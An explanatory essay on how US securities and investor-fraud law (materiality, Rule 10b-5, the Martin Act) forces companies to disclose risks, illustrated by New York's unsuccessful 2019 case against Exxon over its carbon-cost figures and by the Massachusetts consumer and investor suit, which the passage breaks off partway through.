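# Securities and investor-fraud law as a way to expose what companies know about their risks

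## How securities law makes companies reveal what they know

Securities law governs the sale and trading of shares, bonds and other investments. In the United States, its core is two federal statutes, the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), enforces both. The states also have their own securities laws. These rules forbid a company to mislead the people who buy and sell its securities, but they do not stop it from running a dangerous business.

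That purpose often overlaps with public safety. A company whose product poisons people may have to pay damages, recall the product or obey new regulations, and any of those costs lowers the value of its shares, so investors have a financial reason to want to know about the danger. A company that misleads them about it can break the law even if no safety rule required it to warn anyone. Once the information is in a public filing or court record, anyone can read it. State officials, investors and a whistleblower have used the law in this way against Exxon over climate change and against Facebook over the effects of its products. The law now applies more directly to artificial intelligence because SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic did so in November.

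### Required reports and internal files

Securities law makes companies disclose some of what they know in writing. Before first selling shares to the public, a company files a prospectus with the SEC (on Form S-1). After that, it files annual and quarterly reports (Forms 10-K and 10-Q). An SEC rulebook, Regulation S-K, sets most of what these documents must cover outside the financial statements. Item 105 calls for risk factors, a list of the material risks of the investment. Item 303 calls for "known trends or uncertainties" that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on sales or income. Because these trends or uncertainties must be "known," the duty depends on what managers have learned.

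Companies draft these documents themselves, with their lawyers, and the results can be long but uninformative. SEC chairman Atkins (2026) recalled in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure* that when the SEC extended risk factors to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". Risk factors are now on average one of the longest sections of the annual report. In 2020 the SEC began requiring a summary when the section ran past fifteen pages, and many companies just added one to the existing text. The sections are long partly because they also serve as a legal defence, since a company that has warned of a danger can later argue that investors knew about it. As a result, a serious risk may be listed among dozens of routine ones with nothing to distinguish it.

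The other way securities law reveals what companies know is by opening their internal files. If someone alleges that a public statement was false, the natural test is to compare it with what the company's staff were writing at the time. Government agencies can demand documents and testimony before they sue. Private investors usually have to file a suit and persuade a judge to let it go forward before they reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The trial judge in New York's unsuccessful case against Exxon described three and a half years of investigation and discovery in which the company produced millions of pages (Ostrager 2019, *People v Exxon Mobil Corp*). At the trial, the state's lawyers made public scores of internal models and memoranda.

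Employees wrote those papers for one another rather than for investors, which makes them better evidence of what a company knows than a prospectus. But they arrive years late, and often only the opposing lawyers see them, because courts commonly let a company keep business secrets confidential at least until trial. To get them, a plaintiff must first point to a statement that may have been misleading. Even a dull annual report is therefore useful, because it puts the company on record.

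### When a fact is material

A false statement breaks these laws only if it is material, meaning likely enough to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The standard definition comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC, and the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's whole business to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued because it believed the proxy statement (the document that sets out a proposal before a shareholder vote) left out important facts. The appeals court counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose, reasoning that managers afraid of liability would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

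The Court replaced "might" with "would", so a fact left out of the statement is material when it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would have thought it important to the vote. The shareholder has to show that, to a reasonable investor, disclosure would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available", but not that it would have changed anyone's vote. The total mix is all the information reasonably available to investors. Courts apply the same standard to people deciding whether to buy or sell.

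The facts of the case show how the total mix works. The proxy statement failed to mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. It did disclose National's 34% stake, and that five of TSC's ten directors were National's nominees, so the missing title was not obviously important. Another omission was harder to excuse. The statement cited an investment bank's opinion that TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium", but left out the bank's view that the warrants in the payment (rights to buy National's shares) were worth about $3.50 each, when the market price was $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that the premium was 14% using prices from early October, before the deal had pushed up TSC's shares. The Supreme Court declined to hold either omission material without a trial.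 It held that a judge may do so only if reasonable minds could not differ about the omission's importance, which is not the case for most disputed facts.

A danger raises a further difficulty because it may never happen. The Court addressed uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* recounts that a company called Basic publicly denied being in merger talks before a merger was announced. Investors who sold their shares in between said the denials had held the price down. Justice Harry Blackmun judged whether the talks were material, given that they might still have failed, by considering the probability of a merger multiplied by its magnitude.

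Suppose a chemicals company is worth $40 billion, with one billion shares at $40 each, and earns $2 billion a year. Investors believe the chance of a catastrophic leak from its storage tanks is about 1 in 10,000, but the company's engineers have estimated it at 1 in 100 in an internal report. A leak would poison a city's water, bring claims of $300 billion and bankrupt the company, so the shareholders would lose all $40 billion.

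- On the investors' belief, the expected loss is 0.01% of $40 billion, or $4 million: less than half a cent a share.
- On the engineers' estimate, it is 1% of $40 billion, or $400 million: 40 cents a share, and a fifth of a year's profit.
- For comparison, an 80% chance of losing a customer whose business is worth $50 million comes to $40 million, or 4 cents a share.

The leak will probably never happen, but the expected loss from it is ten times the expected loss from a customer's likely departure. A reasonable investor would want to know that the risk of losing everything was a hundred times greater than it had seemed, so the engineers' estimate is material. This calculation does not settle every case, because neither decision sets an amount at which an expected loss becomes material, and the estimates used in the calculation can be disputed. Few companies have a report that gives a single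 probability, and a company whose engineers disagree can argue that it knew nothing definite.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

Even if the estimate is material, whether the company has broken the law depends on what it told investors. If its annual report put the chance of a leak at 1 in 10,000 when managers had the engineers' figure, the company lied. If the company reported that it inspects every tank each year but left out that the inspectors had found the tanks corroding, it told a half-truth, which is a statement that is accurate but misleading because of a missing fact. If the report did not discuss the tanks at all, the company was silent.

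Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against fraud in buying or selling securities, covers both listed and private companies. Its clause (b) bans untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court decided whether the second ban covers silence. A Macquarie subsidiary ran terminals that stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulfur in ships' fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

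Moab, an investor, argued that the cap was just the kind of known uncertainty that Item 303 obliges a company to disclose, and that leaving it out was therefore fraud. The appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously did not. Clause (b) refers to statements made, so a plaintiff has to identify a statement before arguing that an omission made it misleading. The opinion compares a child who keeps quiet about having eaten a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert. Just the second has told a half-truth. A pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even where another rule required the company to speak. (Moab also maintained that Macquarie had told half-truths. The justices left that question aside, along with the question of what exactly makes a half-truth misleading.)

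This limits the law's power to expose dangers, because an executive who avoids the subject of safety gives investors much less to test against the company's files than one who discusses it. The decision leaves two checks on silence. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes a company liable for omitting required facts from the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. The SEC can also still enforce Item 303 itself, although investors cannot recover damages under Rule 10b-5(b) for a breach alone. In *Basic* itself, the Court had observed that directors who wanted to keep merger talks secret could have answered "no comment" instead of issuing the denial that exposed them to suit.

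### Who can sue, and what they must prove

A claimant must prove a material misstatement or half-truth, and may also have to prove some or all of scienter, reliance and loss. Scienter is intent to deceive, or recklessness about deceiving. Reliance means the investor acted on the misleading statement, and loss means the deception cost the investor money. The burden varies a good deal with who is suing and under which law.

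| Who sues | Under which law | Intent (scienter) | Reliance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | No | No |
| SEC | Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act, on the offer or sale of securities | No; negligence is enough | No | No |
| New York's attorney general | Martin Act | No | No | Not to establish a violation; yes to win damages |
| Investors | Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Yes, though a class of investors can often point to the market price instead | Yes |
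| Investors | Section 11 of the Securities Act, on a misleading registration statement | No | Generally no | Damages depend on a fall in the shares' value |

The SEC's two rows are based on *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), in which the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 requires scienter no matter who sues, but that parts of Section 17(a) do not. The Martin Act requires the government to prove less than Rule 10b-5 does. As Ostrager stated the law in the Exxon case, the attorney general must prove a material misrepresentation or omission by a preponderance of the evidence, but does not have to prove intent or reliance. Other states' statutes differ.

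Governments do not have to prove loss because the aim of their enforcement, as Judge Jed Rakoff wrote, "is deterrence, not compensation" (quoted in vLex's *String Of Recent Circuit Court Opinions Impact SEC Enforcement Program*). His case concerned people who had aided a fraud, but the Supreme Court has since ruled similarly on disgorgement, an order to give up the profits of wrongdoing and one of the SEC's main remedies. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) reports that the justices held unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC*, on June 4, 2026, that the agency need not prove that investors lost money. The Justice Department (2026) had argued in its brief that Congress says so clearly when it wants economic loss to be a condition of a securities suit.

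These differences affect when information comes out, as well as who wins. Investors who have lost nothing have no damages to claim, so investor suits tend to follow a fall in the share price, when at least part of the bad news is already public. The SEC or a state attorney general can act while the danger is still hidden, if someone tells them about it. The intent requirement defeats many claims, but it also forces the parties to argue over what executives knew and when, and they cannot get far in that argument without the company's internal files.

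### Only the value of the shares counts

Every claim in the table depends on what matters to an investor. As Ostrager wrote in the Exxon judgment, "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case." Members of the public who face the danger but own no shares have no claim of their own under these laws, and harm to them counts only to the extent that the company would end up paying for it.

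In the chemicals example, a leak would do $300 billion of damage. Shareholders can lose no more than the $40 billion their shares are worth, so the other $260 billion falls on the city and doesn't count toward whether the risk is material. If a statute capped the company's liability at $1 billion, the expected loss to shareholders would drop from $400 million to $10 million, or one cent a share. The company could then plausibly argue that the engineers' estimate was immaterial, even though a leak would be just as likely and would do the city just as much damage.

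The SEC's present leadership wants disclosure to follow this investor's view more closely. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins (2026) announced a review of the whole rulebook in January, citing the *TSC* opinion's warning about trivial information, and in February he called for disclosure rules based on "financial materiality". The agency has also proposed letting companies file one semiannual report in place of three quarterly ones, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Framework* describes. This was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

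Shorter filings might well be more informative if companies cut boilerplate. But one idea that Atkins floated for risk factors is more dangerous for the public. The SEC could declare that a company does not commit a material omission, under some or all of the anti-fraud rules, if it leaves out the effects of publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies. Depending on how the SEC wrote the rule, it could excuse a company for not disclosing a threat because most other companies face it too.

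## New York's Martin Act case against Exxon

In autumn 2015, Inside Climate News and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Exxon's scientists had been studying the warming effect of carbon dioxide since the late 1970s. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had published similar findings. Its spokesman, Frumhoff, wrote in *NY AG's Lawsuit Against ExxonMobil for Climate Fraud* (2018) that all these reports had found that Exxon's executives knew the threat their products posed, yet paid tens of millions of dollars for efforts to cast doubt on it and hold off regulation. In November 2015, New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, subpoenaed the company. The *New York Times* reported that he was investigating whether Exxon had lied to the public about climate change, or to investors about how it might hurt the oil business.

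Four years later Exxon won the case, which Cahill's *New York AG's Martin Act Claims Fail in ExxonMobil Case* (2019) describes as the first climate fraud suit to go to trial. By then the case had less to do with the company's early research than with which carbon price Exxon's planners had used in their spreadsheets and whether the company had given shareholders a different idea.

### The attorney general's powers

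The attorney general issued the subpoena under the Martin Act, New York's 1921 securities-fraud statute. The act lets the office demand documents and question witnesses under oath before deciding whether to sue.

Exxon fought the subpoena and lost. It asked a federal court to stop the inquiry, but the judge found that the facts in Exxon's complaint showed a legitimate reason to investigate, according to a letter the New York Attorney General (2020) sent to the appeals court. In state court, Justice Barry Ostrager, who later decided the fraud case, ruled that the Attorney General's office was entitled to the relevant documents and set a deadline for Exxon to produce them. The investigators obtained over four million pages and interviewed more than 40 people, according to *Exxon Mobil Corporation's Pre-Trial Memorandum* (2019).

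In *Court Rejects New York Attorney General's "Hyperbolic" Complaint* (2020), the law firm Jones Day called the Martin Act one of the broadest state antifraud laws. The act bans any "deception, misrepresentation, concealment, suppression, fraud, false pretense or false promise" in the sale or promotion of securities. In *People v. Federated Radio Corp.* (1926), New York's highest court held that the ban covers conduct that tends to mislead buyers, even if nobody intended to defraud them. Because the misleading statement is itself the violation, the state doesn't have to prove intent or reliance, and a company can violate the act without selling any shares.

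### From climate science to carbon costs

The state sued on October 24, 2018. The New York Attorney General's *Complaint* (2018) alleged that Exxon had defrauded investors by misrepresenting how it was preparing for future climate regulation. The law helps explain why the case moved away from Exxon's climate research from the 1980s. Exxon said it had publicly acknowledged the risk of climate change for nearly two decades, so an investor in 2015 would have learned little about the value of the shares from that research. But its planning for carbon taxes was current and involved large sums, and Exxon had recently made specific statements about it to shareholders.

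Shareholders had prompted those statements. In September 2013, 72 institutional investors with nearly $3 trillion in assets wrote to Exxon through Ceres, a group that organises investors on environmental issues. They were worried about stranded assets, meaning oil and gas that a company has counted on selling but that becomes too costly to extract as governments restrict emissions. Two shareholders then submitted proposals. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked for a report on Exxon's strategy for stranded assets, and the Christopher Reynolds Foundation asked for one on its plans to address climate change. In December Exxon met about 25 representatives of these and other groups in New York. It agreed to publish two reports, and in exchange the sponsors withdrew their proposals before a vote.

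Both reports came out on March 31, 2014. In *Energy and Carbon – Managing the Risks*, Exxon wrote that it was "confident that none of our hydrocarbon reserves are now or will become 'stranded'". To support this, it said it allowed for future climate policy through a "proxy cost of carbon", which might approach $80 a ton in some areas by 2040. The companion report, *Energy and Climate*, gave similar figures. Exxon had no legal duty to publish either report, and the state did not claim that Exxon's annual reports to the SEC were misleading. Without the shareholder proposals, Exxon might not have made any detailed statement that the state could sue over.

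### The proxy cost and the GHG cost

Exxon made two separate assumptions about future climate policy. One team estimated the proxy cost of carbon, which stood for every policy that might reduce fossil fuel use, including carbon taxes, fuel-efficiency standards and renewable energy subsidies. The team used it to forecast world energy demand. Managers used this forecast and supply estimates to set the oil and gas prices assumed in Exxon's plans. A higher proxy cost should therefore have lowered the revenue that Exxon expected from every project.

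Another team set the greenhouse gas (GHG) cost, the amount a project might have to pay for its emissions. Planners entered it as an expense, alongside wages and equipment. If a government required cars to be more efficient, for example, the proxy cost would rise because drivers would buy less petrol, but an oil field's GHG cost would not change because its owner would pay nothing extra to operate it.

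Exxon published figures for the proxy cost but kept the GHG costs in a confidential planning manual, the Dataguide. The state compared the two using the figures below, which are in dollars per ton of emissions. The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries.

| | Published proxy cost | Internal GHG cost guidance before June 2014 | Exxon's 2015 model of the Kearl project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 2030 | $60 | $40 | $4.86 |
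| OECD countries, 2040 | $80 | No figure; some project models held $40 flat | $4.86 |
| Developing countries, 2040 | Up to $40, depending on the country | None in main forecasts until June 2016 | Does not apply |

The state argued that the published reports led investors to believe that Exxon counted the higher figures as an expense of its own projects. If it had not, its assurance about stranded assets was weaker than it looked, because Exxon had never tested its highest-emission projects in the way it described.

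### Kearl under both figures

Kearl is a mine in the oil sands of Alberta, Canada, where Exxon had invested more than $33 billion by 2015. Oil sands hold a heavy, tar-like oil that takes a lot of energy to extract, so producing each barrel causes high emissions. Alberta charged companies only for emissions above a set target. In its 2015 model of Kearl's finances, Exxon assumed it would pay $24.30 a ton on 20% of the mine's emissions, or an average of $4.86 a ton across all of them. It kept that average the same until 2065, the end of the mine's expected life.

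The model included $4.86 million of carbon costs for every million tons that Kearl would emit in 2040. That was 94% less than the $80 million implied by the published proxy cost of $80 a ton. Over the life of the mine, the difference came to more than $11.5 billion, according to the post-trial brief of the New York Attorney General (2019).

This total is undiscounted, meaning it counts a dollar spent in 2050 the same as a dollar spent today, so it makes the gap look larger than it would to an investor in 2015. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar spent in 2050 would have been worth less than four cents in 2015. The state also alleged that the lower carbon costs raised the expected annual return, a measure that allows for timing, by an average of about 0.9 percentage points across fourteen oil sands projects. Exxon's planners considered half a point material when they compared investments.

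Exxon mainly argued that the state had confused two numbers that measured different things. It said the proxy cost included policies that a mine would never pay for directly, so it would normally be higher than the GHG cost. Exxon also argued that the proxy cost had already affected the Kearl model through the assumed oil price, and that the company had no reason to deceive itself into making bad investments. Under the Dataguide, planners who knew the local rules were to use those instead of the default. Rex Tillerson, Exxon's chief executive until the end of 2016, testified that Alberta's government depended on the oil sands for jobs and taxes and did not want to put the industry out of business.

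The argument that the numbers measured different things is persuasive for the years before 2014, but it does not fully explain Kearl. In June 2014 Exxon raised its default GHG cost for OECD countries to match the proxy cost from 2030 onwards, saying it now expected those countries to replace their mix of policies with a single carbon tax. By 2015, Exxon's guidance for Canada therefore matched the published figure, at least for the later years. When planners applied this guidance in Alberta, they warned of "massive GHG costs" and "large write-downs" of the company's estimated reserves, and managers told them to use existing law instead. One planner privately asked a colleague why they had to depart from the guidance.

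Exxon could still argue that Alberta's law was the best evidence of what Kearl would pay. That argument is reasonable for 2016 or 2017 but harder to defend for 2065, since Exxon had told shareholders that it expected governments to tighten their rules.

### The trial

The trial opened in October 2019 before Ostrager, without a jury. Eighteen witnesses testified over twelve days, ten of them current or former Exxon employees. The state sought up to $1.6 billion.

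New York had originally brought four claims. Two were under the Martin Act and a related statute, Executive Law § 63(12), which covers repeated or persistent fraud. The other two were for common-law fraud, which is defined by court decisions rather than statute and requires proof of intent and reliance. The state dropped the common-law claims during closing arguments. It later explained that they had become redundant because a new law had given the Martin Act claim the same filing deadline and the common-law claims offered no further remedy. Exxon objected to the withdrawal because it wanted a judgment clearing it of fraud, and afterwards described the move as a concession that the company had committed none. Ostrager wrote that the dropped claims would have failed too, since the state had not proved even the claims that required less.

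The state had told the court that it would call investors who had been misled, but Ostrager found that none testified to it. Three outside witnesses came closest:

- Natasha Lamb of Arjuna Capital had negotiated the 2014 reports. She said it would have been "very material" to learn that Exxon used the published cost only to forecast demand. She also said that Exxon had acted in good faith and kept its side of the agreement. Ostrager considered her "manifestly biased" against the company, and noted that she did not invest in its shares or recommend them.
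- Michael Garland worked for New York City's comptroller, whose office managed about $1 billion of Exxon stock for the city's pension funds. He called Exxon's use of a carbon cost a "source of comfort". He had not read the reports when they came out, and he did not make the funds' investment decisions.
- Roger Read, an analyst at the bank Wells Fargo, testified by video. In 2016 he had written that Exxon placed a proxy cost "on all of its future developments", and that this put the company ahead of others in preparing for climate risk.

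Read's evidence helped both sides. He had understood Exxon's statements much as the state said an investor would, and he testified that how a company treats its expenses mattered because it can control them. But he did not open the 2014 reports until about a year after they appeared, recalled learning nothing new from them, and never cited them in his research. He rated the shares "outperform" throughout. Ostrager took this as a strong sign that the issue did not affect how professionals valued the company.

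### Why the judge found no false statement

Before the first witness testified, the state accepted that Exxon used two different costs. The remaining question was how the company had described them, and Ostrager found the descriptions accurate. In *Managing the Risks*, after discussing the proxy cost, Exxon said that its businesses had to include "where appropriate, GHG costs in their economics" when they asked for money to invest. He read this as introducing a second measure. Exxon gave no dollar figure for it and did not promise to apply it everywhere. It also said that it did not publish the basis on which it evaluated investments. A careful reader therefore had no grounds to assume that the two costs were equal. Ostrager allowed that Exxon could perhaps have put the sentence about GHG costs in bold type.

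He also found every Exxon witness truthful. All who testified in person denied knowing of any scheme to mislead investors, and several said the company had spent years debating whether to align the two costs before the reports came out.

The state had some good evidence on the other side. In the same report, Exxon said it required that "all significant proposed projects include a cost of carbon", reflecting its best assessment of potential regulation. At the 2016 shareholder meeting, Tillerson said that the carbon price in Exxon's published forecast went into all its economic models, and added, "So we choose to put it in as a cost." If he meant the proxy cost, he contradicted Exxon's position at trial that the proxy cost affected revenue instead. In a footnote, Ostrager found the remark consistent with Tillerson's testimony.

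Exxon's wording was another problem. According to the state, *Energy and Climate* included the statement that "This GHG proxy cost is integral" to the company's planning, which combines the terms "GHG cost" and "proxy cost". Ostrager quoted the sentence without the word "proxy", and treated the combined term as loose wording in employees' documents.

The most awkward document for Exxon was a presentation to its top executives in May 2014, two months after the reports. The speaker's notes recommended raising the internal figures, partly because the reports had "implied" that Exxon used the published costs when evaluating investments. Ostrager did not discuss the notes in his opinion. He observed that no witness had supported the state's view that Exxon made the change because of confusion over the reports. But the Martin Act does not require a bad motive, and the notes are evidence of how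 someone at Exxon thought readers would understand the reports. An appeals court might have weighed this evidence differently. Even if it had found the statements false, the state would also have needed it to reverse Ostrager's finding that they were not material.

### Why he found the statements immaterial

Applying the *TSC* standard, Ostrager concluded that no reasonable investor between 2013 and 2016 would have based a decision on speculative costs, decades away, for projects Exxon had not identified. The statements were also too general to promise any definite result, and they had no effect on Exxon's reported profits or assets.

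Analysts' reports supported him. Exxon's expert Marc Zenner searched nearly 500 of them on the company from 2014 to 2017 for a few terms such as "emissions" and "climate change", and only 6% contained any of the terms. The state had a June 2014 email in which Exxon's head of investor relations wrote that "real investors" cared about the new reports. It also alleged in its complaint that Vanguard, Exxon's largest shareholder, rated one of the company's climate risks "low" based on the published $80 figure. But nobody from Vanguard or any other investor told the court that the true figures would have changed their view.

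The state's attempt to measure the effect on Exxon's projects went badly. Its expert, Peter Boukouzis, replaced the GHG costs in 27 internal models with the proxy cost. He admitted that he did not understand some of the models, and an Exxon planner showed that he had doubled or tripled some results by mistake. Exxon did not use at least 19 of the models to make investment decisions. Even after his changes, the projects earned an average return of 12.7% a year. The figures did not show that higher carbon costs would have stranded the projects, though investors might still care about a lower return.

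The state also said that Exxon should have written down the value of its Mobile Bay gas facility in 2015. Exxon's auditor disagreed. Ostrager added that the alleged loss would in any case have been less than 1% of the company's market value.

The New York Attorney General later argued that Ostrager had made a legal error by considering only decisions to buy or sell shares, and not shareholder votes. New York City's pension funds held Exxon through index funds and could not easily sell, so they protected their money mainly by voting and talking to management. This seems to be the state's best point on materiality. *TSC* was about a shareholder vote, and Exxon's promise to publish the reports had led two shareholders to withdraw proposals that would otherwise have gone to a vote. A federal judge in Texas, hearing an investor class action over the same statements, had also written in 2018 that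 a reasonable investor would probably find the alleged gap significant. But New York decided not to appeal, so no higher court considered the argument.

### The event study

The state tried to prove both materiality and damages with an event study. This method estimates how much a share price would have moved on a given day without that day's news, usually from the movement of the whole market. It treats the rest of the price movement as a possible reaction to the news. If a lie has kept the price too high, the price should fall when the truth comes out. Researchers usually count the remaining movement as statistically significant if there is less than a 5% chance of seeing one that large without any news.

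Eli Bartov, the state's expert, concluded that Exxon's shares had been overpriced from April 2014 to June 2017. He identified three days when he believed part of the truth had emerged.

| Date | News | Fall in share price | Chance of a fall that large without the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2016 | The *Los Angeles Times* reports that California's attorney general is investigating Exxon | 2.14% | About 2% |
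| September 20, 2016 | The press reports an SEC investigation | 1.72% | About 8% |
| June 2, 2017 | New York sets out its allegations in a court filing | 1.43% | About 5.1% |

Using these falls, Boukouzis estimated that shareholders had lost between $476 million, counting only the first date, and $1.6 billion, counting all three.

Ostrager rejected the whole study. Only the first fall met the 5% standard, and Exxon's expert, Allen Ferrell, pointed out that the article behind it concerned climate science, not proxy costs. Two months earlier, the *New York Times* had reported New York's own, very similar investigation, and the shares had not moved significantly. None of the three reports contained a correction by Exxon. Ostrager also agreed with Ferrell that the reasoning was circular, because an investigation is bad news for any company, whether or not it has done something wrong, so a fall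 in the share price does not show that the accusation is true. When the SEC closed its inquiry without requiring Exxon to change any of its filings, the shares again did not move.

Exxon also stressed that its share price had not risen when the reports came out, but this was a weaker objection. A misleading statement can keep a price from falling without pushing it up, particularly if it repeats what investors already believe. Exxon had already published the same map of proxy costs in 2013.

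The state's main difficulty was that the gap between the two costs, which it accused Exxon of hiding, was in confidential documents and could hardly have affected the share price until someone revealed it. Of Bartov's three dates, June 2, 2017 comes closest to such a revelation, because the state made its accusations about Exxon's accounting for climate risk in a filing that day. The price change was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level, and when Ferrell adjusted for movements across the oil industry, it was not significant even at the 10% level. The full complaint in October 2018 did not move the price significantly either. If the gap mattered to investors, its effect on the price was too small for an event study to detect reliably.

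### What became public

Exxon won, but the case made public much that the company had kept secret. The 97-page complaint quoted internal emails a year before the trial, and at the trial the state released scores of models and memos. The Dataguide's carbon figures had been almost entirely confidential until then.

These papers showed that some managers had doubted the internal figures. In April 2010 Exxon's greenhouse gas manager wrote to colleagues that the $40 assumed internally for 2030 was low and that the published $60 was "likely more realistic". A year later he suggested making the two figures match. The manager responsible for getting the internal figures approved replied that Tillerson "has seemed happy with the difference previously", and the difference remained for three more years.

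The papers also gave a rough idea of how exposed the business was to carbon prices:

- In 2007 Exxon calculated that a carbon price of $20 a ton would add $1.8 billion to the annual costs of its oil and gas production by 2020.
- Another internal analysis found that its US refineries would stop making a profit at $30 a ton.
- Planners at Cold Lake, an oil sands site, found that the published proxy cost would shorten its life by 28 years and cut its reserves by more than 300 million barrels.

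Shareholders had asked for this sort of information in 2013, but they got much less of it from the reports Exxon agreed to write. One memorandum also cast doubt on how much effect the proxy cost had. A planning manager wrote that Tillerson chose the oil prices for the company's plans based more on the "signal" they would send to staff than on where planners expected the market to go.

The disclosures were limited. Only a tiny fraction of the millions of pages became evidence in open court, and many of the models were for projects that Exxon had not pursued and might never pursue. The documents concerned what climate regulation would cost Exxon, rather than what climate change would do to everyone else. They added little on what Exxon's scientists had known decades earlier, the question that had started the inquiry. The public also learned only in 2018 and 2019 about decisions that Exxon had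 mostly made between 2010 and 2016.

The investigation may have changed Exxon's behaviour before it informed the public. In June 2016, seven months after the subpoena, Exxon added carbon costs for developing countries to its main planning guidance. That year it also began to include those costs when checking whether its assets had lost value. The state pointed out the timing but did not prove that the subpoena caused the changes, which the Paris climate agreement of December 2015 could also explain.

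Exxon's position that there was never anything to find has a lot of support in Ostrager's opinion, but ExxonMobil (2018) went too far in calling the allegations "baseless". The company blamed political opportunism and lobbying, and after the trial its lawyer, Anderson (2020), told the federal appeals court that the verdict had exonerated it. Ostrager called the complaint "hyperbolic" and remarked on Schneiderman's "politically motivated statements". However, an analyst who covered Exxon had understood its statements as the state described, and the speaker's notes for Exxon's own executives had warned that the reports implied that reading.

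Others concluded that investor law was the wrong tool. Ostrager wrote that nothing in his opinion absolved Exxon of responsibility for contributing to climate change, and that the case before him was about securities fraud. Merritt Fox, a professor of securities law at Columbia, called this distinction "the gist of the decision" in The New York Times' *New York Loses Climate Change Fraud Case Against Exxon Mobil* (2019). The public's complaint was that Exxon had helped to cause climate change and had misled people about it. The case became so narrow because, to use the Martin Act, the state had to turn that complaint into a claim that shareholders had overpaid because they misunderstood a planning assumption. The choice of law is a less convincing explanation of why the state lost. A securities case with a misled investor and a clear fall in the share price might have succeeded, but New York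 had neither, even after reading four million pages.

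## Massachusetts's consumer and investor suit against Exxon

On October 24, 2019, two days after the New York trial opened, Massachusetts Attorney General Maura Healey sued Exxon. According to Courthouse News' *Exxon Faces Two-Front War With Massachusetts Suit*, her complaint ran to 211 pages, more than twice the length of New York's. It repeated New York's accusation about carbon costs and also accused Exxon of hiding from investors and petrol buyers what its scientists knew about climate change. Seven years later, no court has decided whether any of these accusations are true.

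### What the complaint added

New York's investigation began with Exxon's early climate research, but that research played little part in the case that went to trial. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Complaint* (2019) made it central again. In 1980 an expert hired by Exxon and the oil industry's trade association told them that warming of 2.5°C, expected by 2038, would halt world economic growth. A year later an Exxon scientist told managers it was "distinctly possible" that the long-term effects would be catastrophic for a large part of the world's population. The state's lawyers read a 1982 Exxon chart as forecasting 395 to 415 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2019, and in May 2019 the level passed 415. Yet in the 1990s Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told the public that the evidence was inconclusive.

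To sue on behalf of investors, Massachusetts had to explain why this research affected the value of Exxon's shares. It pointed to what it called systemic risk. In 2018 Exxon forecast that demand for energy would rise until 2040, led by growing economies in Asia, including India's. The state replied that in June 2019 Chennai, an Indian city of nine million people, had run out of water. If climate change stops India from growing as forecast, Exxon will sell less oil there. On this theory, what Exxon knew about the severity of climate change was also information about its future sales.

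The theory covers some of the public harm that investor law usually leaves out. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies loses money if climate change damages the whole economy, even if Exxon does well. The state described this wider loss as a danger to Exxon's investors. But it is hard to show that Exxon's private knowledge would have changed the total mix of information available to investors, because the state alleges violations since at least 2012, and by then anyone could read detailed forecasts of climate change by independent scientists. The state's best reply is that investors would still have wanted to know that Exxon privately believed those forecasts.

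The 2019 complaint contained four claims, and the state kept three when it amended the complaint in June 2020.

| Claim | Who was allegedly misled | Alleged deception | Kept in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | Investors | Exxon played down the threat of climate change to the world economy and its own business | Yes |
| Proxy cost of carbon | Investors | Exxon used lower carbon costs internally than it published | Not as a separate claim |
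| Product advertising | Consumers | Exxon promoted Synergy petrol and "green" Mobil 1 motor oil as reducing emissions, without disclosing that using such products causes climate change | Yes |
| Greenwashing | Consumers | Exxon presented itself as a leader in protecting the environment and developing clean energy | Yes |

In its *Application for Direct Appellate Review and for Expedited Consideration* (2021), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office described the amendment as refining and updating its allegations. The amendment was probably also partly a response to New York's loss on the proxy cost issue six months earlier.

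### What Chapter 93A requires

Healey sued under Chapter 93A, the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans "deceptive acts or practices in the conduct of any trade or commerce" and covers the marketing of securities as well as petrol. The attorney general can write regulations that interpret this ban, and one of them makes it a violation to withhold a fact from buyers if disclosing it "may have influenced" them not to buy. This standard is close to the "might" test that the Supreme Court rejected in *TSC* as too loose for federal securities law.

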